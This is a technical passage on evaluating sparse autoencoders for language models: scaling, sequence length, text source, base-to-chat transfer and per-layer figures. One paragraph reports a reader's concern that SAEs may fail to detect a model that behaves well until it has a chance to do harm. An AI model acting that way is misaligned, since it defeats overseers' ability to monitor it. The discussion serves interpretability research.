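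$$\text{FVE}_{\text{unit}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[1 - c^2]}{1 - \|\bar{u}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the unit vectors. When $\bar{u}$ is close to zero, FVE is simply the average squared cosine similarity, so a cosine of 0.9 at every token gives 81%. When the tokens share a common direction, there is less variance to explain. With $\|\bar{u}\|^2 = 0.5$, the same cosine gives only 62%.

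Rescaling also gives tokens nearly equal weight. A unit vector's squared distance from the mean is at most 4, so a massive activation can't dominate the total as it does with raw activations.

To see whether this raises or lowers FVE, let the evaluator multiply each reconstruction by the token's true norm and compare it with the raw activation. Let $e$ be the squared error on the unit vector. If both the raw activations and the unit vectors have a mean of zero,

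$$\text{FVU}_{\text{raw}} = \text{FVU}_{\text{unit}} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e, \|x\|^2)}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}.$$

Per-token rescaling lowers FVE when the SAE has smaller relative errors on activations with large norms, as it usually does when it has learned to reconstruct massive activations. Rescaling raises FVE when the activations with the largest norms have the largest relative errors. Real activations rarely have a mean of zero, and centring can change FVE by different amounts with and without rescaling. An evaluator therefore needs the stored norms to convert one FVE figure into the other.

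OpenAI computes its figures on activations scaled to unit norm, so the FVE of 0.58 to 0.66 implied by its GPT-4 formula describes how well the SAEs reconstruct directions. That FVE isn't comparable with one computed on raw activations, even if both papers call the metric normalized mean squared error.

L0 also slightly undercounts the numbers needed to reconstruct the original activation. Undoing the normalization requires the activation's norm and the mean of its components, two numbers per token that L0 leaves out, like the extra number in Delisle and Tan's bypass.

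### Restoring the norm in the spliced run

The spliced-in vector must have the right length, even though most current language models normalize the input to each attention module and MLP. This is because those modules add their outputs to the residual stream at a fixed scale. If an MLP adds a vector of norm 10 to an activation of norm 100, the activation's direction changes only slightly. If the evaluator has spliced in a unit vector, the same addition almost completely determines the new direction.

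Naihin and Stambler tested how much norms and directions matter in Qwen3-8B. At each of three layers, they swapped either the directions or the norms within 500 random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions produced 87 to 2,560 times as much KL divergence as swapping norms. This probably understates the norm's importance, because two random tokens often have similar norms. In another test, they multiplied norms by factors between 0.5 and 5. A random direction then did only 2.2 times as much damage as a rescaled norm at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. A unit vector at layer 27 would be about 400 times too short, far outside the tested range.

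Gao and colleagues describe their spliced run as replacing the residual stream with "the reconstructed value", which doesn't specify the scale. They probably restored the norm, because a loss recovered of 98.2% would be hard to reach with unit vectors in the residual stream. Restoring each token's exact norm gives the model information that the latents didn't encode. Using one average norm for all tokens avoids this, but in a model with massive activations it would make the first token's activation far too short.

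### Normalizing only the encoder

An SAE can also ignore the norm when it selects latents and still reconstruct the full activation. In an ordinary encoder, the score of a latent is an inner product, $\|w_i\|\,\|x\|\cos(x, w_i)$, so longer activations produce larger scores. Naihin and Stambler replace it with

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}, \qquad x_c = x - b_{\text{dec}}.$$

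The score is an ordinary inner product with encoder rows of equal length when $a = 1$, and depends only on direction when $a = 0$. Training determines $a$, which can be shared by all latents or separate for each one. The decoder still has to reconstruct $x$ at its original length, so FVE keeps its usual meaning.

They trained BatchTopK SAEs with $k = 80$ and 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. They also measured how accurately the single best latent could classify text in eight datasets:

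| | Standard encoder | Cosine, shared $a$ | Cosine, separate $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| FVE, quarter of tokens with the highest norms | −184 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Single-latent accuracy | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Learned $a$ | n/a | 0.258 | 0.076 (mean) |

The three overall FVE values are almost identical, although the SAEs learned very different latents. Of the standard SAE's latents, 55,789 had no close match in the cosine SAE, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms. When Naihin and Stambler used only matched latents, the cosine SAE's advantage in accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2. The advantage also depended on the model and task. It was only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B and disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use layer normalization. The standard SAE was better at classifying sentiment.

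The FVE of −184 is hard to reconcile with the overall 0.770. Naihin and Stambler explain that the variance within the high-norm quarter is small compared with the total variance, so its errors add little to the overall figure. But they also report that the standard SAE's reconstructions in this quarter were 9.5 times as long as the activations. Even if a reconstruction that long pointed in exactly the right direction, its squared error would be $(9.5 - 1)^2$, or about 72, times the activation's squared norm. If that ratio is typical of the quarter, these tokens alone would lower the overall FVE to about −17 or below.

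The two figures therefore probably come from different sets of tokens or different encoding rules. In the other three quarters, FVE was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the overall value, which is consistent with the overall evaluation having left out the extreme tokens. An independently trained SAE had an FVE of −136 in the same quarter, so the failure isn't limited to one training run.

Another variant gives the encoder only unit vectors and then rescales the reconstruction to the true norm of $x_c$. Its FVE was 0.767, so using the true norm didn't help. One possible reason is that the true norm is not the best length for an imperfect reconstruction. With a mean of zero and a cosine of 0.88, the best length gives an FVE of about 77%, while the true norm gives about 76%. The design failed without rescaling, however. In short training runs at layer 27, versions with rescaling reached an FVE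 of about 0.55, while versions without it reached 0.08 to 0.14 and had about 89% dead latents. Latents limited to values between 0 and 1 couldn't add up to vectors with a norm of about 400.

### When the scale is missing or wrong

An auditor who downloads an SAE without its normalization constant can get every metric wrong, because the encoder biases and thresholds are only valid at the activation scale used in training. For example, if 40 latents have an encoder input of 3 on some token, another 400 have an input of 0.3, and all have a threshold of 1, L0 is 40. If the auditor forgets to divide the activations by a constant of 5, the inputs become 15 and 1.5, and all 440 latents are active. Dividing twice gives inputs of 0.6 and 0.06, so no latent is active and the SAE outputs only its decoder bias. FVE is then close to zero at best, and the spliced loss is similar to that of mean ablation.

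With a TopK SAE, the auditor can't detect a wrong normalization constant from L0, which stays at $k$ at any scale. The mistake affects only the reconstruction, through the biases. Without biases, the SAE's output would grow in proportion to its input, and a wrong constant would do no harm as long as the auditor used the same one to convert the output back.

The auditor can also scale the input correctly but forget to convert the output back. For an otherwise perfect SAE, the squared error is then $(1 - s)^2\|x\|^2$. With $s = 1/5$, FVE falls from 100% to 36% if the mean is zero, and to −156% if the squared mean is three times the variance. L0 remains correct, so a normal L0 with a very poor FVE suggests a mistake after encoding. An L0 far from the published value suggests a mistake before encoding.

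L0 and FVE can move together even without a scaling error. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise while training JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256. At the two noisiest settings, the noise pushed encoder inputs below the thresholds, and L0 fell to 122 and 203. At another setting, L0 was 30% above the target. FVE and L0 had a correlation of 0.75 across all settings.

Naihin and Stambler also applied cosine scoring to a standard SAE without retraining it. In one test, L0 rose from 80 to 500 and FVE fell by 18 to 33%. In another, FVE fell from 0.709 to 0.599 and L0 fell to 55, but single-latent accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763. An improvement in one metric therefore isn't evidence that the auditor used the right scale.

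The language model itself may also have changed since the developer trained the SAE. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained Pythia-160M on its own output and compared it with a copy trained on real text. When they applied the original SAEs to both models, the differences in reconstruction and sparsity between the two grew over five generations for every SAE size and type tested. Fine-tuning the SAEs removed most of the difference in reconstruction. Training a model on its own output can change the direction of its activations as well as their scale, so correcting the normalization constant alone may not be enough.

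### Converting a BatchTopK SAE to a fixed threshold

After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule of a BatchTopK SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) specifies that this threshold comes from the training data. It is therefore also tied to a scale. Under the batch rule, L0 equals $k$ on any text and at any scale, provided that enough latents are positive. Under the fixed threshold, L0 depends on both the text and the scale. An evaluator who keeps the batch rule can therefore miss a scaling error that would change L0 under the fixed threshold. Naihin and Stambler's mismatch test could produce an L0 of 500 only because they didn't apply the batch rule, which would have capped it at 80.

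L0 can differ from $k$ even on the training text, because Bussmann and colleagues average thresholds from different batches. Suppose $k$ is 60 and two batches have thresholds of 2 and 4, which average 3. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 might reduce the first batch to 45 active latents per token, and lowering it from 4 to 3 might increase the second to 90, giving an average L0 of 67.5. The gap should be small for large random batches, because their thresholds are nearly equal.

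High-norm tokens can cause a larger gap. With 100 tokens and $k = 60$, the batch rule keeps 6,000 latent activations. If one token with a huge norm takes 2,000 of them, the other 99 tokens average about 40 each. An evaluator who excludes that token only from the average gets an L0 of about 40. Excluding it from the batch as well brings L0 back to 60, because all the activations kept then belong to the other tokens. With a fixed threshold, the high-norm token doesn't affect the L0 of the others. But if such tokens were common when the developer estimated the threshold, L0 on ordinary text can stay near 40 for an SAE published with $k = 60$.

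## How do the length and source of the evaluation text change the figures?

An SAE usually gets its best figures on text that resembles its training text in length and source. In GPT-2 small, an SAE that barely affects the model's predictions at the sequence length used in training can ruin them on longer sequences. Changing the source usually does less damage but can still have a large effect. When researchers switched from ordinary documents to a chat model's own answers, one SAE's variance explained fell from 69% to 54% and its L0 rose from 101 to 168.

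### The GPT-2 small dispute

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs with about 25,000 latents each in the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each SAE reconstructs the residual stream at the input of one layer, so the layer 0 SAE reconstructs the embedding and the layer 1 SAE reconstructs the output of the first transformer block. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. He gave GPT-2 small's original loss as 3.3 and reported spliced losses between 3.32 and 3.57.

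Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, tested the same weights at layers 1 and 7 with his own code, and later repeated the test on OpenWebText:

| Evaluation | Layer | FVE | L0 | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 1 | 98.4% | 14.7 | 3.33 |
| Marks, first dataset | 1 | 92% | 17.5 | 5.95 |
| Marks, OpenWebText | 1 | 95% | 15 | 6.45 |
| Bloom | 7 | 93.1% | 57.3 | 3.45 |
| Marks, first dataset | 7 | 82% | 65.4 | 4.29 |
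| Marks, OpenWebText | 7 | 86% | 59.2 | 4.38 |

On OpenWebText, Bloom and Marks measured nearly the same L0 but very different increases in loss. The layer 1 SAE added 0.03 to the loss by Bloom's measurement and about 3.15 by Marks's, roughly a hundred times as much. It raised the loss less than the layer 7 SAE did in Bloom's evaluation, but about three times as much as the layer 7 SAE in Marks's.

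Loss recovered would have made the disagreement less obvious. If the ablated loss were 10 (an invented value), the layer 7 SAE would score 97.8% using Bloom's spliced loss and 83.9% using Marks's. Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, warns that loss recovered makes residual-stream SAEs look better than they are.

Marks thought the bug was equally likely to be in his code or in Bloom's. Bloom first suspected that his own losses came from a single small batch at the end of training, but he averaged over more batches and still found a low loss. He also corrected his variance explained, because Marks had noticed that the code used the uncentred formula, but the figures barely changed. Finally, he generated text with an SAE spliced in. It seemed about as good as the original model's, which he thought ruled out losses as high as Marks's.

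Marks also found that fewer latents ever fired (54% at layer 1, against Bloom's 83%). But he checked only 8,192 tokens, and a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of never firing in a sample that small.

Another possible cause was padding, the filler tokens that bring short sequences up to a fixed length. Models predict padding easily, so counting it would have made Bloom's losses look too low, but Bloom said he used little of it. Bloom asked whether Marks had used the wrong hook point, but Marks had already checked that his activations matched those from TransformerLens, the library that Bloom's tutorial uses. Switching to OpenWebText brought Marks's FVE and L0 closer to Bloom's, but the spliced losses went up.

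They then tried exchanging SAEs. One of Marks's SAEs performed very badly when Bloom ran it through his own code. Bloom's code subtracts the decoder bias from the activation before encoding, and he concluded that Marks's code didn't. Adding the bias back by hand gave reasonable results for that SAE. But Marks's code did subtract the bias, and adding it back helped only some of Marks's SAEs, so Bloom withdrew the explanation.

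Logan Riggs, a third researcher, traced the discrepancy mainly to a difference in conventions, though Bloom had put the probability of a simple bug at 80%. Riggs loaded Bloom's SAEs and got results similar to Bloom's, but performance fell sharply beyond the first 128 tokens. Bloom had trained and evaluated the SAEs on sequences of 128 tokens, while Marks had measured the loss on sequences of any length. When Marks limited his sequences to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's results.

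Marks's SAE for layer 1 of Pythia-70M did not degrade on longer sequences, although he too had trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens. He guessed that the reason might be how the models encode position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to the residual stream for each position, whereas Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position inside the attention computation. His other guess was that it helped to train on sequences of varying length, with the shorter ones padded on the left. Another participant found the first guess unsurprising, because handling longer sequences was a main reason for inventing rotary embeddings.

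The discovery did not settle which loss Bloom should have published. Marks saw a case for the 128-token figure, because the SAEs did well at the task Bloom had trained them for. But anyone who used them in GPT-2 small on ordinary inputs would soon get very bad results. He suggested reporting the increase in loss both at the training length and on sequences of arbitrary length.

### Measuring every position

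In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) tested the same SAEs on 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText, split into 1,024-token sequences. They averaged L0, squared error and delta loss separately for each position and layer, and excluded the first position because its activation is large.

All three measures followed reasonable trends up to position 128 and rose steeply afterwards. The degradation was worst at about layers 1 to 4. Anders judged a late-layer SAE to be good up to about 200 tokens, and the layer 0 SAE to be good only up to the training length. At first he looked only at positions that were powers of two, where everything beyond 128 looked terrible. He saw the more gradual decline when he followed Riggs's advice to plot every position.

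Changing an SAE's sparsity setting normally moves L0 and squared error in opposite directions. When both rise together, the SAE is probably receiving activations unlike those it was trained on. Anders and Bloom mention text with more complex information as another possible reason for an unusual L0. Such text could also make an SAE activate more latents and still leave a larger error, so the pattern alone doesn't identify the cause.

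In the earlier dispute, Marks probably measured L0 and FVE mostly on short sequences and only the loss on long ones. L0 rises steeply with sequence length, so if he had computed it on very long sequences, it should have been far above Bloom's.

The figures get worse as the share of positions beyond the SAE's training length grows. Suppose an SAE trained on sequences of 128 tokens adds 0.15 to the loss at each of the first 128 positions and 1.5 at every later one. The average delta loss is 0.15 in sequences of 128 tokens, 0.83 in sequences of 256 and 1.33 in sequences of 1,024, where seven eighths of the positions are beyond the training length.

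An evaluator can get all of these figures from one long run. Each token in GPT-2 depends only on earlier tokens, so the first 128 positions have the same activations and losses whether the sequence stops there or continues. The original loss must cover the same positions as the spliced loss, because language models usually predict better with more context. If the original loss is 3.3 over 128 tokens and 3.1 over 1,024, an SAE with a spliced loss of 3.25 over 1,024 tokens has a delta loss of 0.15. Subtracting the 128-token original loss instead would give −0.05.

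Anders and Bloom also spliced in an SAE at an early layer and applied other SAEs to the resulting activations at later layers. They used only the first 100 positions to exclude the effect of length. Most of these early replacements increased the later SAEs' L0, and they also tended to increase the later SAEs' squared error. An SAE's figures on the original model are therefore not a reliable guide to its performance when a researcher splices in several SAEs at once.

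### Unfamiliar positions or a wider shift?

One reader suggested that the SAEs couldn't represent the position vectors for positions beyond 128. An evaluator could test this by using the SAE to reconstruct only the rest of the activation, then adding the correct position vector. Anders agreed that this was probably most of the problem at layer 0, where the activation is just the token's vector plus the position's. He was less convinced about later layers, where activations are at least ten times larger and the position vector is therefore only a small part of the SAE's input. Another participant expected unfamiliar activations in general to disrupt the encoder, and thought position was part of the problem but probably not most of it.

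*Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, a research note from a 2024 training program, examined Bloom's layer 0 SAE. Each activation at layer 0 is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so the researchers could compute every combination of token and position. They found that about 50 of the SAE's 24,576 latents respond to position, each over a limited range within the first 128 positions.

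Past position 128, these latents became active in combinations that normally indicate much earlier positions. Latents for particular tokens also became noisy, and some fired where they shouldn't. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" fired on the word fragment "leep" late in a sequence. The reconstruction error was far larger than the error from a random vector of similar length.

The note attributes this to two kinds of error. The SAE has no latents for the new position vectors, so it can't reconstruct them, and its encoder was not trained to keep them from activating other latents. This explains the failure at layer 0 well. The evidence is less direct at later layers, but the damage was worst in the early layers, where the position vector makes up more of the activation. This pattern would be expected if position vectors were a large part of the cause, but a general mismatch between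 short and long texts would not obviously produce it.

The researchers suspect that a little more training on longer sequences would fix the SAE. They also doubt that the result matters much for modern language models, which don't use learned position vectors of this kind.

### Position effects in newer models

Short sequences can still flatter an SAE slightly in a newer model. *Gemma Scope* tracks squared error and delta loss by position for SAEs with 131,000 latents in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, on sequences of 1,024 tokens with special tokens left out. The squared error starts close to zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. It then develops differently at the three sites:

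| Site | Squared error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention output | Keeps rising, but is almost flat after about 100 tokens |
| MLP output | Peaks around the tenth token, then declines slightly |
| Residual stream | Keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

*Gemma Scope* suggests that attention is most useful when it has a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do much of their work on short local patterns. If so, the attention output would carry more information later in a sequence and be harder to reconstruct. Bloom had similarly noticed that in GPT-2 the number of active latents sometimes increased over the course of a prompt.

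Lower error on early tokens has little effect on an average unless the sequences are very short. If the first 10 tokens have a squared error of 10, later tokens have 20, and the variance is 100 throughout, FVE is 81.6% for sequences of 64 tokens and 80.1% for sequences of 1,024. The true effect on FVE could be smaller, because activations may also vary less at early positions, which would lower the variance in the denominator along with the error.

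Delta loss at individual positions was very noisy in Gemma 2, though it seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens, mainly in the residual stream. Measuring by position takes many sequences, because each sequence contributes only one token to the average at each position. The 100,000 tokens that Anders and Bloom used make up only about 98 sequences, which was enough to show a steep rise after position 128 but not to measure an effect as small as the one in Gemma 2.

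*AdaptiveK* (2025) describes an SAE that adapts to the estimated complexity of a text. Its developers trained it on sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that every reconstruction metric varied by less than 5% with position. The cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, for example, stayed between 0.954 and 0.957. The unexplained fraction varies more, though still only slightly. If the mean activation is zero and the reconstruction has the best possible length, this fraction is one minus the squared cosine, so it ranges from 9.0% down to 8.4%, a relative difference of 6%. But the examples the paper gives are shorter than the training length, such as the first 256 or 500 tokens, so the result isn't evidence about longer sequences.

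### Text from another source

When Marks switched to OpenWebText, the text Bloom had trained on, FVE rose from 92% to 95% at layer 1 and from 82% to 86% at layer 7, while L0 fell by 14% and 9% respectively. Some of this improvement may be sampling noise, if he used as few tokens as he did for counting active latents. Spliced loss also rose, but this doesn't contradict the improvement, because GPT-2 small may have had a different original loss on the first dataset.

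Familiar text scores better partly because it contains more of the phrases that were common in the SAE's training data. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) argues that SAEs partly memorize the most common short sequences of tokens. More frequent sequences had lower reconstruction error and activated fewer latents. So a corpus full of common phrases will tend to give a lower error and a lower L0 than one full of rare words, even if both are in English.

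Delta loss also varies with the kind of text. *Gemma Scope* compares several parts of the Pile, which is not the dataset used to train its SAEs. The SAEs did best on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of formulaic exercises, and worst on Europarl, a multilingual set of European Parliament proceedings. The developers conjecture that the SAEs struggled with Europarl because their training text was mostly English.

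Anders and Bloom tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks in which the model has to supply a particular word. In Lambada, it is the last word of a passage. The model's accuracy was 26.6% without an SAE, and splicing one in lowered it only a little at early layers but appreciably at late ones. In the Children's Book Test, the word is missing from a sentence that follows 20 sentences of a story. Accuracy was 41.9% without an SAE, fell to about 0% with one at an early layer, and stayed at about two thirds of its original level with one at a later layer.

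The reversal has more to do with length than with subject matter. Children's Book Test prompts are long compared with the 128-token training sequences, and the early layers are the ones that fail beyond that length. Isolating the effect of the source would require comparing texts of equal length.

The Lambada results also showed that average loss can hide damage to a specific answer. Anders and Bloom sorted the questions into four groups by whether the model answered correctly before and after splicing. The groups had roughly the same distribution of delta loss, because delta loss was averaged over the whole passage and the answer is a single token.

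### Is text from the training distribution a fair test?

Developers often evaluate an SAE on held-out text, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not part of it. This prevents the SAE from getting credit for memorizing particular passages, but it still favors the SAE. Let $L(\theta, Q)$ be the average training loss of an SAE with weights $\theta$ on text from source $Q$. Training on source $P$ looks for the weights $\theta_P$ that minimize $L(\theta, P)$. For any other source,

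$$L(\theta_P, Q) - \min_\theta L(\theta, Q) \ge 0,$$

and the difference is zero when $Q$ is the training source, if training has fully succeeded. On its own kind of text the SAE is then as good as its design allows. On other text, an SAE with the same design but different training could usually do better.

The inequality still allows other text to give a higher figure than training-type text, because some text is easier, as the mathematics exercises were for Gemma Scope. The inequality also applies to the full training loss, including the sparsity penalty, so FVE or L0 alone can be better on unfamiliar text, though the combination of the two is usually worse.

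The choice of text can determine which of two SAEs scores better. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) studies SAEs trained for a specific domain and judges them by L0, FVE and loss recovered with a zero-ablation baseline. All else equal, such an SAE should probably beat a general one on text from its domain and lose to it on a broad sample. Either result could be correct, but only for the kind of text used in the evaluation.

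One argument for in-distribution testing is that developers should measure how well an SAE does the task they trained it for. This is persuasive when comparing training methods, because changing the text source would add a second influence on the result. It is much weaker when a developer claims that an SAE will help others study a model in use, because the relevant text is then whatever those people will give the model.

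In the comments on Anders and Bloom's post, one reader found the good results up to about 200 tokens encouraging but took the other tests as further evidence that SAEs fail even slightly outside their training distribution. That would be a problem for detecting a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm, since the harmful behavior might appear only in unfamiliar situations. Another commenter objected that unusual behavior doesn't have to involve unusual activations, because a model might handle a new situation with the same internal features it uses elsewhere. The objection is reasonable, but it means that SAEs have to be measured in each kind of situation, not only on web text.

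### Moving an SAE from a base model to a chat model

A chat model is a base model, trained to predict general text, that has had further training on conversations. The evaluator who applies a base model's SAE to a chat model changes the language model and often the text too. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, separated these changes. They trained one SAE on Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, both at layer 16 and both on the Pile. They then tested both SAEs on the chat model with three kinds of text, leaving out activations with extreme norms:

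| SAE | Text | L0 | FVE | Original loss | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Pile | 101 | 69.2% | 1.70 | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Base | Pile | 126 | 60.9% | 1.70 | 0.10 | 98.85% |
| Chat | Model's answers | 168 | 54.4% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 97.67% |
| Base | Model's answers | 190 | 49.7% | 0.16 | 0.33 | 97.42% |
| Chat | User prompts | 95 | 62.6% | 3.25 | −0.08 | 100.9% |
| Base | User prompts | 147 | 52.3% | 3.25 | 0.00 | 99.95% |

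Kissane and colleagues concluded that the SAEs transfer surprisingly well. Loss recovered on the Pile supports this conclusion, since the base and chat SAEs differ by only 0.16 points. But on the same text, the base SAE uses 25% more latents than the chat SAE, leaves 27% more of the variance unexplained and adds about 25% more to the loss. Kissane and colleagues list the unrealistic zero-ablation baseline among the limitations of their work.

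Changing the text had a larger effect than changing the SAE. Evaluating the chat SAE on the model's answers instead of the Pile lowered its FVE by 15 points and raised its L0 by two thirds. Replacing the chat SAE with the base SAE on those answers lowered FVE by only another 5 points. So an SAE trained on a chat model can still fit chat text poorly if its training data was ordinary documents. The sample was small, with answers to only about 50 instructions.

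The loss columns need careful reading because the original losses differ so much. The researchers had the model choose its most probable token at every step, so its answers contain only tokens it considered likely, and the original loss on them is only 0.16. The chat SAE nearly triples this loss, to 0.46, but its loss recovered is still 97.67%. On user prompts, the same SAE lowers the loss. Chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write, so its predictions there can be poor enough that disturbing its activations improves them. *Gemma Scope* found the same effect with Gemma 2 9B and gave the same explanation.

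Delta loss is easier to interpret when the answers are sampled at random from the original model's own probabilities. Those probabilities then match the distribution of the answers exactly, so the expected delta loss equals the KL divergence and can't be negative. *Gemma Scope* sampled 1,024 answers this way from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. SAEs trained on the base model added almost as little loss as SAEs trained on the chat model, but the gap in variance unexplained was larger. The developers speculate that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and that it may also add new features that matter for reconstruction but have little effect on the next token.

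Rescaling the chat model's activations to the average norm of the base model's lowered L0 but made the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity very slightly worse, so a difference in overall scale doesn't explain the gap.

Transfer also depends on the pair of models. Kissane and colleagues found that it worked for Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat and base weights were unusually far apart. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024) likewise reports a significant loss of performance for Gemma-2b and acceptable results for Mistral-7B, and concludes that transfer is sensitive to how developers fine-tuned the model.

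Leaving out the extreme activations changed these results greatly. These activations came from only 0.2% of the tokens in the Mistral chat model, nearly all of them BOS tokens and line breaks. With them included, the base SAE's L0 on the Pile rose from 126 to 170, its FVE fell from 60.9% to 32.2%, and its mean squared error grew from 1,327 to 724,350. The researchers then trained the base SAE further on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens of the Pile, compared with the 800 million used to train the chat SAE from scratch. After this training, the base SAE had an L0 of 86 and an FVE of 65.4% with every token included.

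The researchers also cannot have used a pooled FVE for these results. With all tokens included, the chat SAE had a mean squared error of 1,054 and an FVE of 69.4%. If the FVE were pooled, the base SAE's figures would imply a variance of about 1.07 million, and the chat SAE, tested on the same activations, would score 99.9%. The researchers probably used the per-token formula, since they trained with SAELens.

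### Padding, packed documents and chat templates

Texts rarely have exactly the length an evaluator wants, and the usual remedies, such as padding, can change the figures. Suppose half the positions in an evaluation are padding, and both the original and the spliced model predict the padding perfectly. In the earlier example with an original loss of 3.3 and a spliced loss of 3.45, the averages fall to 1.65 and 1.725, so delta loss halves from 0.15 to 0.075. If zero ablation gives a loss of 10 on both text and padding, loss recovered rises from 97.8% to 99.1%. *Gemma Scope* avoids this by excluding padding from every average.

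The alternative to padding is packing, which joins several documents into one sequence. A token at position 500 may then be only 20 tokens into its document, so position no longer measures how much relevant text came before. If attention can cross document boundaries, the end of one document also affects activations at the start of the next. Packing should therefore blur the kind of position effect seen in Gemma. It wouldn't prevent the failure beyond 128 tokens in GPT-2 small, because that model's position vectors depend on a token's position in the whole sequence.

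An evaluator can avoid both methods by using only documents that are long enough, but this changes the source. Requiring at least 1,024 tokens removes short news items and forum posts and leaves a larger share of essays and reports. When an evaluator cuts long documents into pieces, most pieces begin in the middle of a text, so the model lacks the earlier context. Two evaluations with the same corpus and context length can therefore use quite different activations.

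Chat models use a template of fixed markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. The opening user marker comes before any text that varies, so its activations are the same in every conversation. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, these activations also have much larger norms than those of other tokens. When the Gemma Scope developers trained SAEs for this model, they put the user marker before each ordinary document and the model marker after it, but did not train on the user marker's activations. Including the opening user marker in an evaluation affects FVE in the same way as including BOS.

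The template also affects the loss. If 10 of the 100 tokens in a conversation are markers that both models predict with certainty, a delta loss of 0.30 on the other tokens becomes 0.27 overall. The loss also depends on which positions receive reconstructions. Kissane and colleagues spliced the SAE in only at the answer when they measured answers, and only at the prompt when they measured prompts. In the answer measurements, the model therefore read the prompt with its original activations, and splicing at every position would probably have increased the loss further.

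## How does the choice of layer change the figures?

A developer who releases SAEs for every layer of a model can report very different figures depending on which layer they choose. In one suite of 30 SAEs, the best layer leaves 1.1% of the variance unexplained and the worst leaves 12.7%, although all 30 have the same size and nearly the same L0. The best-scoring layers differ between models, between metrics, and between the residual stream and the outputs of attention modules and MLPs.

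### Two suites with different profiles

Joseph Bloom's release for GPT-2 small, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, gives figures for each of its 12 layers. Six of them show the pattern:

| Layer | FVE | L0 | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.2 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.8 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.7 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.1 | 3.45 |
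| 10 | 91.12% | 53.8 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.2 | 3.57 |

The worst layer is layer 10 by FVE, layer 9 by L0 and layer 11 by spliced loss. The SAE at layer 9 explains five points less variance than the one at layer 3 but harms the model's predictions slightly less.

The original loss is 3.3, and the delta loss ranges from 0.02 at layer 0 to 0.27 at layer 11. One reader of Bloom's post pointed out that 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B on the Pile. Another replied that the two numbers come from different text and different tokenizers, but guessed that the comparison was about right. If so, the damage at layer 11 is close to that of replacing the 2.8B model with the 410M one, while the damage at layer 0 looks negligible.

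The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* covers all 30 layers of a small open language model. Its developer used identical settings everywhere, with 18,432 latents and a target of 50 active ones:

| Layer | 0 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.953 | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.967 | 0.928 | 0.873 |

FVE changes little over the first eleven layers, jumps between layers 10 and 11, and then declines almost steadily to the last layer. The developer stopped training the autoencoders for layers 27 to 29 while their FVE was still rising, so the true gap between the best and worst layers is probably smaller. The developer ran no loss-based tests, so these figures don't show whether layer 11 is the best layer for preserving the model's predictions.

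Both suites have an average FVE of 94.9%, which hides the differences between layers. GPT-2's best layer is the first, SmolLM2's is in the middle, and adjacent layers of SmolLM2 differ by five points.

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports a different pattern in a third model, a transformer for clinical data. It uses SAEs with 16 active latents at ten points from the input to the output. On both datasets compared, FVE is close to 1.000 at the input, reaches its lowest point at layer 6 and then partly recovers. The middle layers are therefore the hardest to reconstruct in this model, although they are the easiest in one of the other two.

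### Embeddings, norms and a fixed penalty

The input to the first layer is easy to reconstruct because the model hasn't processed it yet. In GPT-2 small, it is the sum of one vector for the token and one for the position. An SAE can use one latent for a common token and a few more for the position, which is consistent with an L0 of 12 and an FVE above 99%. Each later layer adds information from the surrounding text, so the same token can have many different activations.

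The label "layer 0" refers to this easy case in Bloom's suite, but *Gemma Scope* uses it for the first transformer block. Its layer 0 residual-stream SAE therefore reconstructs that block's output, which corresponds to Bloom's layer 1. Bloom's suite also has no SAE for the output of the last block. An average over "all layers" can therefore include the embeddings and leave out the final output, or the reverse.

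Activation norms also grow with depth because every layer adds to the residual stream. Bloom used the same penalty coefficient at every layer, and Georg Lang pointed out to him that a fixed coefficient encourages sparsity less strongly when activations are larger. This would explain why L0 rises in later layers.

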